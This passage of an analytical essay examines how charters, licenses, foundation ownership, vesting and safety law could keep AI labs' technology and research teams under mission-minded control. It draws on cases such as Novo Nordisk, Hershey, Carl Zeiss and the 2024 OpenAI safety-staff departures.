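Governments have ways to control technology besides holding shares. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The year before, China had changed its export rules to require companies to get permission before transferring recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to foreigners. An export rule can bind anyone who transfers the technology, including an engineer who has left the company. Private guardians cannot make such rules and have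 to rely on the company's contracts.

| Guardian | License | Other transfer of technology | Loss of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Could veto a trademark license granted by the chief executive; its power over the parent company was disputed | No express veto | No power |
| Holder of a steward-ownership veto share | No veto unless the license amounts to a sale of the company | No veto unless the transfer amounts to a sale of the company | No power |
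| US government at US Steel | Not in the published terms | Not in the published terms, unless production or jobs move abroad | Can stop the company from moving jobs abroad, but not employees from resigning |

### What studies of foundation-owned companies found

Foundations that control ordinary businesses have a much longer record than either type of golden share. Denmark has about 1,300 of these industrial foundations, including those that control the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Usually a founder donated a controlling stake to the foundation, which can't be bought because it has no owners.

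Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several coauthors have done most of the statistical research on foundation-owned companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of steward ownership usually cite Thomsen's research as showing that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. At constant rates, that means about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies disappear each year, compared with 5.6% of the others.

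Ownership cannot account for the whole difference in survival. Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, while a general sample contains many young businesses that soon fail. Researchers can adjust for age, size and industry, but not easily for whatever made a founder confident enough to set up a foundation. A company may also disappear from the records because a competitor bought it, even though its factories and staff carry on under another name. Foundation ownership makes such a purchase unlikely, which improves survival figures even when the business is no healthier.

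*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Thomsen and Rose, avoids part of this problem because it covers only companies listed on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange. The foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as the others, which is good evidence that a company can prosper without owners who seek profit for themselves. The result does not show that the foundations made their companies do anything unprofitable for a mission.

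In *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), Børsting and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid somewhat more and kept their employees longer. A lab might hope for the same, but the higher pay could explain much of the retention, and few of these employees are likely to have received offers like those Meta made to AI researchers.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies and found that those at a greater distance from their foundations, for example with separate directors, tended to perform better financially. Having separate directors should also make it easier for a foundation to judge whether the company is keeping to its purpose. At OpenAI, however, nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

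### Novo Nordisk, Hershey and the assets that cannot resign

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk while owning a little over a quarter of its shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded faster changes to the board than the directors wanted. Seven directors, including the chairman, announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chairman became chairman of the company the following month. The foundation got what it wanted within weeks, and no buyer was waiting to hire the company's scientists as a group.

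A rival that hired Novo Nordisk's scientists would gain less than Microsoft would have gained from OpenAI's staff in 2023. The scientists could take their knowledge with them, but the main American patent on semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, runs until about 2032. The rival would also need regulators' approval and factories able to make the drug. Factories matter so much that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's investment company bought the manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion in 2024 and sold three of its plants to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion.

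A charitable trust that supports a school for children from low-income families controls the Hershey Company. Milton Hershey gave the trust his fortune in 1918. It has about 80% of the company's votes but only a minority of the shares. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the trust's investments, and Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community, a judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Klick and Sitkoff estimated that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Hershey stayed independent because a public official could overrule the trustees, as two attorneys general did in part when OpenAI's directors tried to give up control.

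Hershey has made KitKat bars in the United States since 1970 under license from the British company Rowntree. Nestlé bought Rowntree in 1988 and makes KitKat almost everywhere else, but it cannot take back the American rights while Hershey keeps the license, which reportedly ends if someone buys Hershey. A board that licenses its company's technology may likewise bind every later board, including one that guardians appoint to reverse the decision.

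Fried and Reiter doubt that investors can learn much about OpenAI from Hershey or Novo Nordisk. The foundations that control those companies need dividends to pay for their charitable work, so their interests mostly match those of other shareholders. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, has a mission that may require it to give up profit. This difference also limits what mission guardians can learn from the two companies. Their histories show that foundation control can last for decades, but not that it can last when it regularly costs the company money.

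Valuable plants and brands alone do not keep a company independent. Like Hershey, Cadbury was a chocolate company whose founding family built a town for its workers, and its brands were equally famous, but no trust controlled it. Kraft bought it in 2010 and within days confirmed that it would close a factory near Bristol that it had said it hoped to keep open. Hershey's legal structure gave the trust and the attorney general the power to prevent such a purchase. That power mattered because almost everything a buyer would want came with the shares.

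The German optics company Carl Zeiss shows what can happen when a company's people are separated from its plants. A foundation had owned it since the late nineteenth century. In 1945, before the Soviet army took over the city of Jena, American forces moved dozens of the company's leading managers and scientists west. The Soviet authorities later dismantled much of the Jena factory and sent specialists to the Soviet Union. The group in the west had left most of its equipment behind, but it built a new company at Oberkochen that became a world leader in optics. The new company placed itself under a re-established Carl Zeiss Foundation and won the rights to the name in American courts. The foundation's purpose survived in the west because the people who left wanted to keep it. They had help from the occupying power and a famous brand, and they had not left for a better offer, but even in precision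 manufacturing they proved more valuable than the plant.

An AI lab today is more like Zeiss in 1945 than Hershey. Its model weights and customer contracts are valuable, but the weights lose value within months unless researchers improve them, and labs protect their methods mostly as trade secrets, which are harder to enforce than drug patents. A trust or foundation can probably protect a lab from takeover and impatient shareholders, as the Danish foundations do for their companies. The Danish evidence gives much less reason to expect it to keep a team together, because those companies seldom face a single buyer who wants the whole team and can put it to work immediately.

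For the same reason, these companies provide no test of the prediction that guardians concerned only with their own company's conduct will hold out longer against a walkout. None of them is known to have faced a walkout on the scale of OpenAI's. The closest case is the departure of Novo Nordisk's directors. The foundation held firm, but it could replace seven directors far more easily than a lab could replace its researchers. If AI takes over most of the research, a lab's value will shift toward its models and machines, and companies like Novo Nordisk will become a better guide.

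## Contract and charter terms that could cover people and technology

No guardian at OpenAI, Anthropic or Ben & Jerry's has had a tested power over both a licensing deal and a mass departure of staff. Lawyers could write some of the missing powers into charters, licenses and pay agreements. Few AI companies are known to have tried, so most of these terms exist only as suggestions.

### A veto over licenses and model weights

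A charter could require the guardians' written consent before the company licenses its main technology or lets anyone else hold its model weights. This veto would cover ordinary licenses and license-and-hire deals, but not employee resignations.

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, sees few legal obstacles to giving guardians a veto over matters the board would otherwise decide alone, even in an ordinary corporation. Startups routinely give investors this type of veto over matters such as dividends, and Delaware lets a charter contain almost any governance rule that does not contradict mandatory law.

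A contract under section 122(18) is easier to adopt but less secure. Weiss notes that directors' duties to the company limit what they may sign and might later oblige them to break the contract and pay damages. Investors could promise in advance not to sue over safety decisions, but Delaware courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never for intentional breaches of loyalty.

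Ben & Jerry's independent directors could veto trademark licenses. Weiss says Anthropic's trust could initially block specific matters. However, the company's September 2026 charter is known only to give the trustees notice before a capable model is transferred.

Investors want similar protection for their money. EquityZen's *The Death of the "Backdoor" Exit* (2026) reports that some new charters treat a license of core technology as a sale of the company if the chief executive and key engineers move to the licensee. Investors can then vote on the deal, and the proceeds go to stockholders in the order the charter sets. Another term requires a separate investor vote if executives and key staff would receive more than a set share of the proceeds, such as 20%. EquityZen, a marketplace for private companies' shares, does not name any company that uses either term.

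The first term would have helped Groq's stockholders, who, according to Kwon, say Nvidia's deal left them with little more than a shell. The second might not have helped, because by the stockholders' figures, executives and employees received about $3 billion of the $20 billion, or 15%. Neither term protects a mission, since investors can approve any deal that pays them enough.

### Drafting a veto with a dollar threshold

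A simple version of the guardians' veto, invented here as an illustration, might read:

> The company may not grant a license worth more than $100 million without the guardians' written consent.

A rival willing to pay $400 million for a lab's model weights, training methods and research team can divide the deal so that no single license reaches the limit.

| Part of the deal | Payment | Wording that would catch it |
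|---|---|---|
| License of the model weights to the rival | $90 million | Require consent for any transfer of weights, at any price |
| License of the training methods to the rival's subsidiary | $90 million | Treat a buyer, its affiliates and anyone acting with them as one party |
| License of improved methods six months later | $90 million | Add together all deals within two years |
| Waiver of claims over the hiring | $30 million | Count waivers as well as licenses |
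| Signing bonuses for the research team | $100 million | Count payments to staff and stockholders |

The National Venture Capital Association's 2024 model charter, the *Certificate of Incorporation*, already addresses part of this problem by covering a sale or exclusive license made through "a series of related transactions". Its drafting notes suggest naming important assets, such as intellectual property. They also warn that a buyer could take over a whole business but leave out enough assets that the deal falls short of "substantially all".

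A buyer could still argue that two deals were unrelated, so a fixed period is safer. But adding deals together requires the guardians' consent only from the second license on, after the company has handed over whatever the first one covered. That is too late for model weights, because nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

Price is also a poor guide to danger. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financings in which investors can veto a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. That limit suits investors, who mainly want a good return. Guardians have as much reason to fear a cheap license to a careless company as an expensive one. A better clause would therefore use the threshold only for less sensitive technology:

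> Without the guardians' written consent, the company and its subsidiaries may not (1) let anyone else hold or copy the weights of its advanced models, at any price, or (2) license other technology, or give up claims over the hiring of its staff, if the buyer's deals total more than $100 million over any two years. The total includes everything that the buyer, its affiliates and anyone acting with them pay or promise to the company, its stockholders or its staff, in money or any other form. An agreement without the required consent has no effect, and the company must tell every buyer this before signing.

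The words "any other form" matter because a cloud company might pay in computing capacity. The clause also needs exceptions for large customers, which could spend more than $100 million on ordinary access to a model without holding the weights, and for cloud providers, which may need a copy to run the model for the lab's customers. The exception for cloud providers should apply only if the provider cannot use the weights for its own research and the lab can withdraw them.

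A rival can avoid the clause by hiring the team without paying the lab. But it would lack the weights and permission to use the lab's secrets, so the clause would at least make the move slower and riskier.

### When guardians would still consent

Even a perfectly drafted veto works only if its holder is willing to use it. Weiss imagines a startup whose guardians care only about a product's net value to society. A safety feature would raise that value by 10, but an investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

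| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Without the threat | Under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release, and the company fails | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case, the guardians give in because a less safe product is better than none. Only guardians who put reducing risk above everything else would refuse, and they would also block products that do more good than harm. A buyer could put guardians in the same position by offering to license the technology without safeguards and threatening to hire the team even if they refuse.

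Guardians also need to understand the technology well enough to judge a deal. Weiss suggests that professional guardians could serve several startups, which would share the cost of their expertise. If the same guardian had powers at both the lab and the buyer, its oversight could continue after a team moved. But no such profession exists yet, and competing labs that shared a guardian might face antitrust objections.

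Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company whose sale an outsider can block, and founders to put in less effort if guardians can replace them over a debatable safety question. Famous labs can impose unusual terms because investors compete to fund them, but an average startup can't. A lab should therefore adopt a veto while it has several willing investors, before it urgently needs one partner's money or machines.

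### Safety conditions that follow the technology

A license could require the company that receives the technology to test each new model for dangerous abilities, keep the safeguards in place, protect the weights from theft and admit inspectors. The license would end if the company broke these terms.

Such conditions are lawful in principle, and an ordinary corporation can accept them. Weiss points out that the directors of such a corporation may take safety seriously if they believe unsafe AI is bad for business, and access to valuable technology would give them another commercial reason to do so.

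The wording of a license affects what the owner can do about a breach. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of a free license for model-railroad software as conditions of permission to copy it. The owner could therefore sue a violator for copyright infringement, which makes it easier to get a court order stopping the violation than suing for breach of contract does. Copyright may not protect model weights, because no person writes them. If it doesn't, a lab would have to rely more on contract and trade secret law.

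Meta's licenses for its downloadable Llama models forbid certain harmful uses and let Meta end the license after a breach. None of the most prominent license-and-hire deals is known to contain similar conditions. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI includes safety guardrails, but they are not public.

Guardians would need a veto over changes to a license as well as over the original, because a lab can negotiate protections away. In 2025, OpenAI negotiated away the term that excluded artificial general intelligence from Microsoft's license.

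A license could also set safety conditions on the use of a departing team's knowledge. Like Inflection's license, it would let the buyer's new employees use what they know without risking a lawsuit. This protection would last only while the buyer applied agreed safety measures to any model the team helped build. The duty would bind the buyer, and each researcher would remain free to leave. This is only a suggestion, and it would give the lab little leverage once its secrets were out of date.

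Enforcement is the main weakness. After a license-and-hire deal, the company that granted the license may have few technical staff left, and its former leaders work for the licensee. Guardians would need their own right to inspect the licensee and end the license, as well as money to pay for experts. The licensee could also train a new model on the licensed model's outputs and then claim to have stopped using the original, so the license conditions should cover any model built that way. If the company depends on the licensee for computing capacity, it may be unwilling to end the license.

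### Keeping the right to sue

Inflection gave up claims over the hiring of its staff. A charter could require the guardians' consent before a company does this. The rule might apply when a rival hires, for example, ten or more of the company's researchers within six months. No AI lab is known to have this rule. It should be lawful, because the claims belong to the company and the charter can limit what the board does with them.

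The rule would cover both a license-and-hire deal and a team hire in which the rival pays only to avoid legal claims. A board could evade it by keeping the company's claim but never suing. Under the federal trade secrets act, the company generally has three years to sue after it discovers the misappropriation, or should have discovered it. Guardians could close this gap if they had the right to require that directors with no ties to the rival decide whether to sue.

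Because careful recruiting is usually lawful, the right to sue gives a lab only limited protection. The rule should apply only to claims against the rival, so the lab can reassure employees that it will not pursue them for leaving.

### Slow vesting and charity pledges

A lab can give staff shares they earn only by staying for many years. This is lawful in California as long as the company does not take back what people have already earned, and it covers every type of resignation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls vesting periods much longer than three years impractical because they would deter recruits. But Suleyman's reported ten-year schedule at Microsoft suggests that a rich buyer can make a long wait attractive to someone it badly wants. Such a buyer can also replace the shares a recruit gives up, which is the easiest way to defeat slow vesting.

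Someone who has promised most of her shares to charity gains less personally from a high valuation, so she may find it easier to support a costly safety decision. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, and the company's early job advertisements offered to add to employees' gifts of stock.

But a pledge may also make a researcher cheaper to hire. Suppose she has $10 million of unvested shares and has promised to donate 80%. If she leaves, she personally loses only $2 million, so a rival could make up her loss with that amount instead of $10 million. The pledge would help keep her only if she valued the charities' loss almost as much as her own. The pledge also wouldn't normally cover what the rival pays her.

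*Amoral Drift* describes a proposal that would put pressure on the owners as well. The company would borrow at a low interest rate from lenders who share its mission, and the debt would convert to shares if the founders abandoned that mission. The loan agreement could define a license-and-hire deal as abandonment. The lenders would then own part of the remaining company, including its license fee, leaving less for the other owners. But few lenders are likely to accept these terms, and the conversion would not affect money the buyer paid directly to staff.

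### A vote for staff

Staff already influence a lab because they can leave, but that influence is crude. A charter could let them elect a director, or require their approval for a major license. Delaware companies can do this by issuing employees a class of shares that carries voting rights but no share of profits. Anthropic's class E stock is a limited example. German law goes further, giving employees half the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 workers.

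A staff vote would cover a license directly and might prevent some resignations by giving employees another way to object. At OpenAI in 2023, a secret ballot would have given the board a more accurate count than the employees' letter did of how many wanted Altman back and how many were only afraid of being left behind.

The vote could also work against the mission. Employees with valuable shares may support a lucrative license, and a buyer can promise jobs to enough of them to win the vote. A charter could bar anyone with an offer from the buyer from voting, but offers can be informal and hard to prove. A safer version would let staff delay a license or send it to the guardians, but not approve one the guardians had rejected. No leading AI lab is known to give its staff that power.

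### Departure as a safeguard

Terms that keep researchers at a lab are justified only if the lab deserves to keep them. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues decided that OpenAI did not, and they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei later said, in an interview that Weiss quotes, "We left OpenAI because of concerns around the direction". An enforceable noncompete could have stopped them from founding a competing lab.

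The dissenters who founded Anthropic also needed money. The company's first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, when the median for such rounds was $11 million. It was led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The next round raised $580 million, compared with a median of $23 million. Dissenters who could not attract such investors might have had to choose between joining another large company and leaving the field.

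Anthropic gave researchers a place to work under different safeguards, but it also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. The net effect on AI safety depends on whether Anthropic's example improved its rivals' conduct more than the added competition rushed them, and nobody has measured either effect. Fried and Reiter count later departures of this kind as a cost, arguing that OpenAI's directors undermined their own mission in 2023 partly because the most safety-minded researchers eventually left and started ventures that could compete with the company.

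In 2024, OpenAI lost much of its safety staff over several months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. Jan Leike, who and Ilya Sutskever together led the team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May. He wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing capacity. He joined Anthropic the same month, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August. Kokotajlo estimated that month that nearly half of the about 30 people working on long-term AI risks had left.

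Outsiders could have learned more from these departures. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take back shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it soon released most former employees from the promise.

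Some evidence suggests that employees who left and spoke out influenced OpenAI. Its board announced a safety and security committee less than two weeks after Leike's criticism. The board may already have planned the committee, and Altman was one of the committee's first members, but it later gained independent leadership and the power to halt releases. Former employees also joined the public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general then negotiated stronger terms, although it is impossible to say how much the former employees contributed.

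Resignation serves as a warning, but it also removes from the lab the people most likely to object next time. The warning works best when those who leave can explain why they left and someone with power over the lab will listen.

### Restraining the buyer without trapping dissenters

A useful test for each term is how it would have affected Kokotajlo, who left in protest, and how it would affect a large company trying to hire a whole team.

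| Term | Effect on a large buyer | Effect on a researcher who leaves in protest |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over licenses and weights | Needs the guardians' consent for the technology | None |
| Safety conditions in a license | Must meet the conditions or lose the license | None, if they bind only the buyer |
| Limit on waiving claims | Cannot buy legal peace without consent | None, if individuals are exempt |
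| Slow vesting | Has to replace the shares recruits give up | Loses unearned pay |
| Charity pledge | May pay less to replace personal losses | Loses less personally, but the charities may lose too |
| Staff vote | May need employees' approval for the license | Loses the vote on leaving |
| Promise never to criticize the lab | Almost none | Cannot warn the public |

The first three terms do best because they apply when a buyer wants something from the company, not when an employee resigns. Slow vesting does worse because employees who leave in dissent forfeit as much as those who leave for a better offer, and a rich buyer can reimburse the second group. A lab could reduce the harm to dissenters by letting staff keep some unvested shares if an independent panel found that they had left over a serious safety concern. This is only a suggestion, and some people would invent safety concerns to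 keep their shares.

A rule triggered only by the number of people who leave would be more dangerous than one triggered by a license or a waiver. It could apply to employees who leave to start a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did, as easily as to a large competitor that hires away much of a lab's staff. A rule triggered by a license or a waiver would affect a new lab only if it wanted the old lab's technology or a promise not to sue.

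### Rules for whoever holds the technology

None of these terms can bind a rival that hires a team lawfully and signs nothing, but a public safety law can. Such a law could require every company with a sufficiently capable model to test it, protect its weights and report accidents, whether the company built the model, licensed it or hired the people who made it. Drug law is similar in that a new medicine needs approval no matter where its inventors used to work.

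*Amoral Drift* concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to companies' private arrangements. A law covering every lab would also answer much of Fried and Reiter's objection that companies without guardians do what guarded ones refuse to do.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects certain safety employees who warn the authorities. A researcher who moves between two large developers therefore still works for a company with these duties. But the act defines a developer by the models it trains, so a company that only licensed a finished model might not be covered. A law designed for licensing deals would have to cover companies that possess a model's weights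 as well as those that train models.

Outside rules have their own weaknesses. Lawmakers often use computing power to decide which models to cover, but better training methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous. Compliance costs burden new labs more than rich ones, which could leave dissenters with fewer places to go. A company might also move its work to a country with weaker rules. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly, so they see some value in guardians inside a lab. Weiss doubts that guardians have the necessary technical knowledge, and regulators may lack it too.

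A company's mission may promise more than the law requires, since laws usually set only a minimum. Sometimes the government even asks a lab to do less. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, no safety statute required the company to keep its limits, so it could refuse to drop them only because the people who controlled it were willing to.
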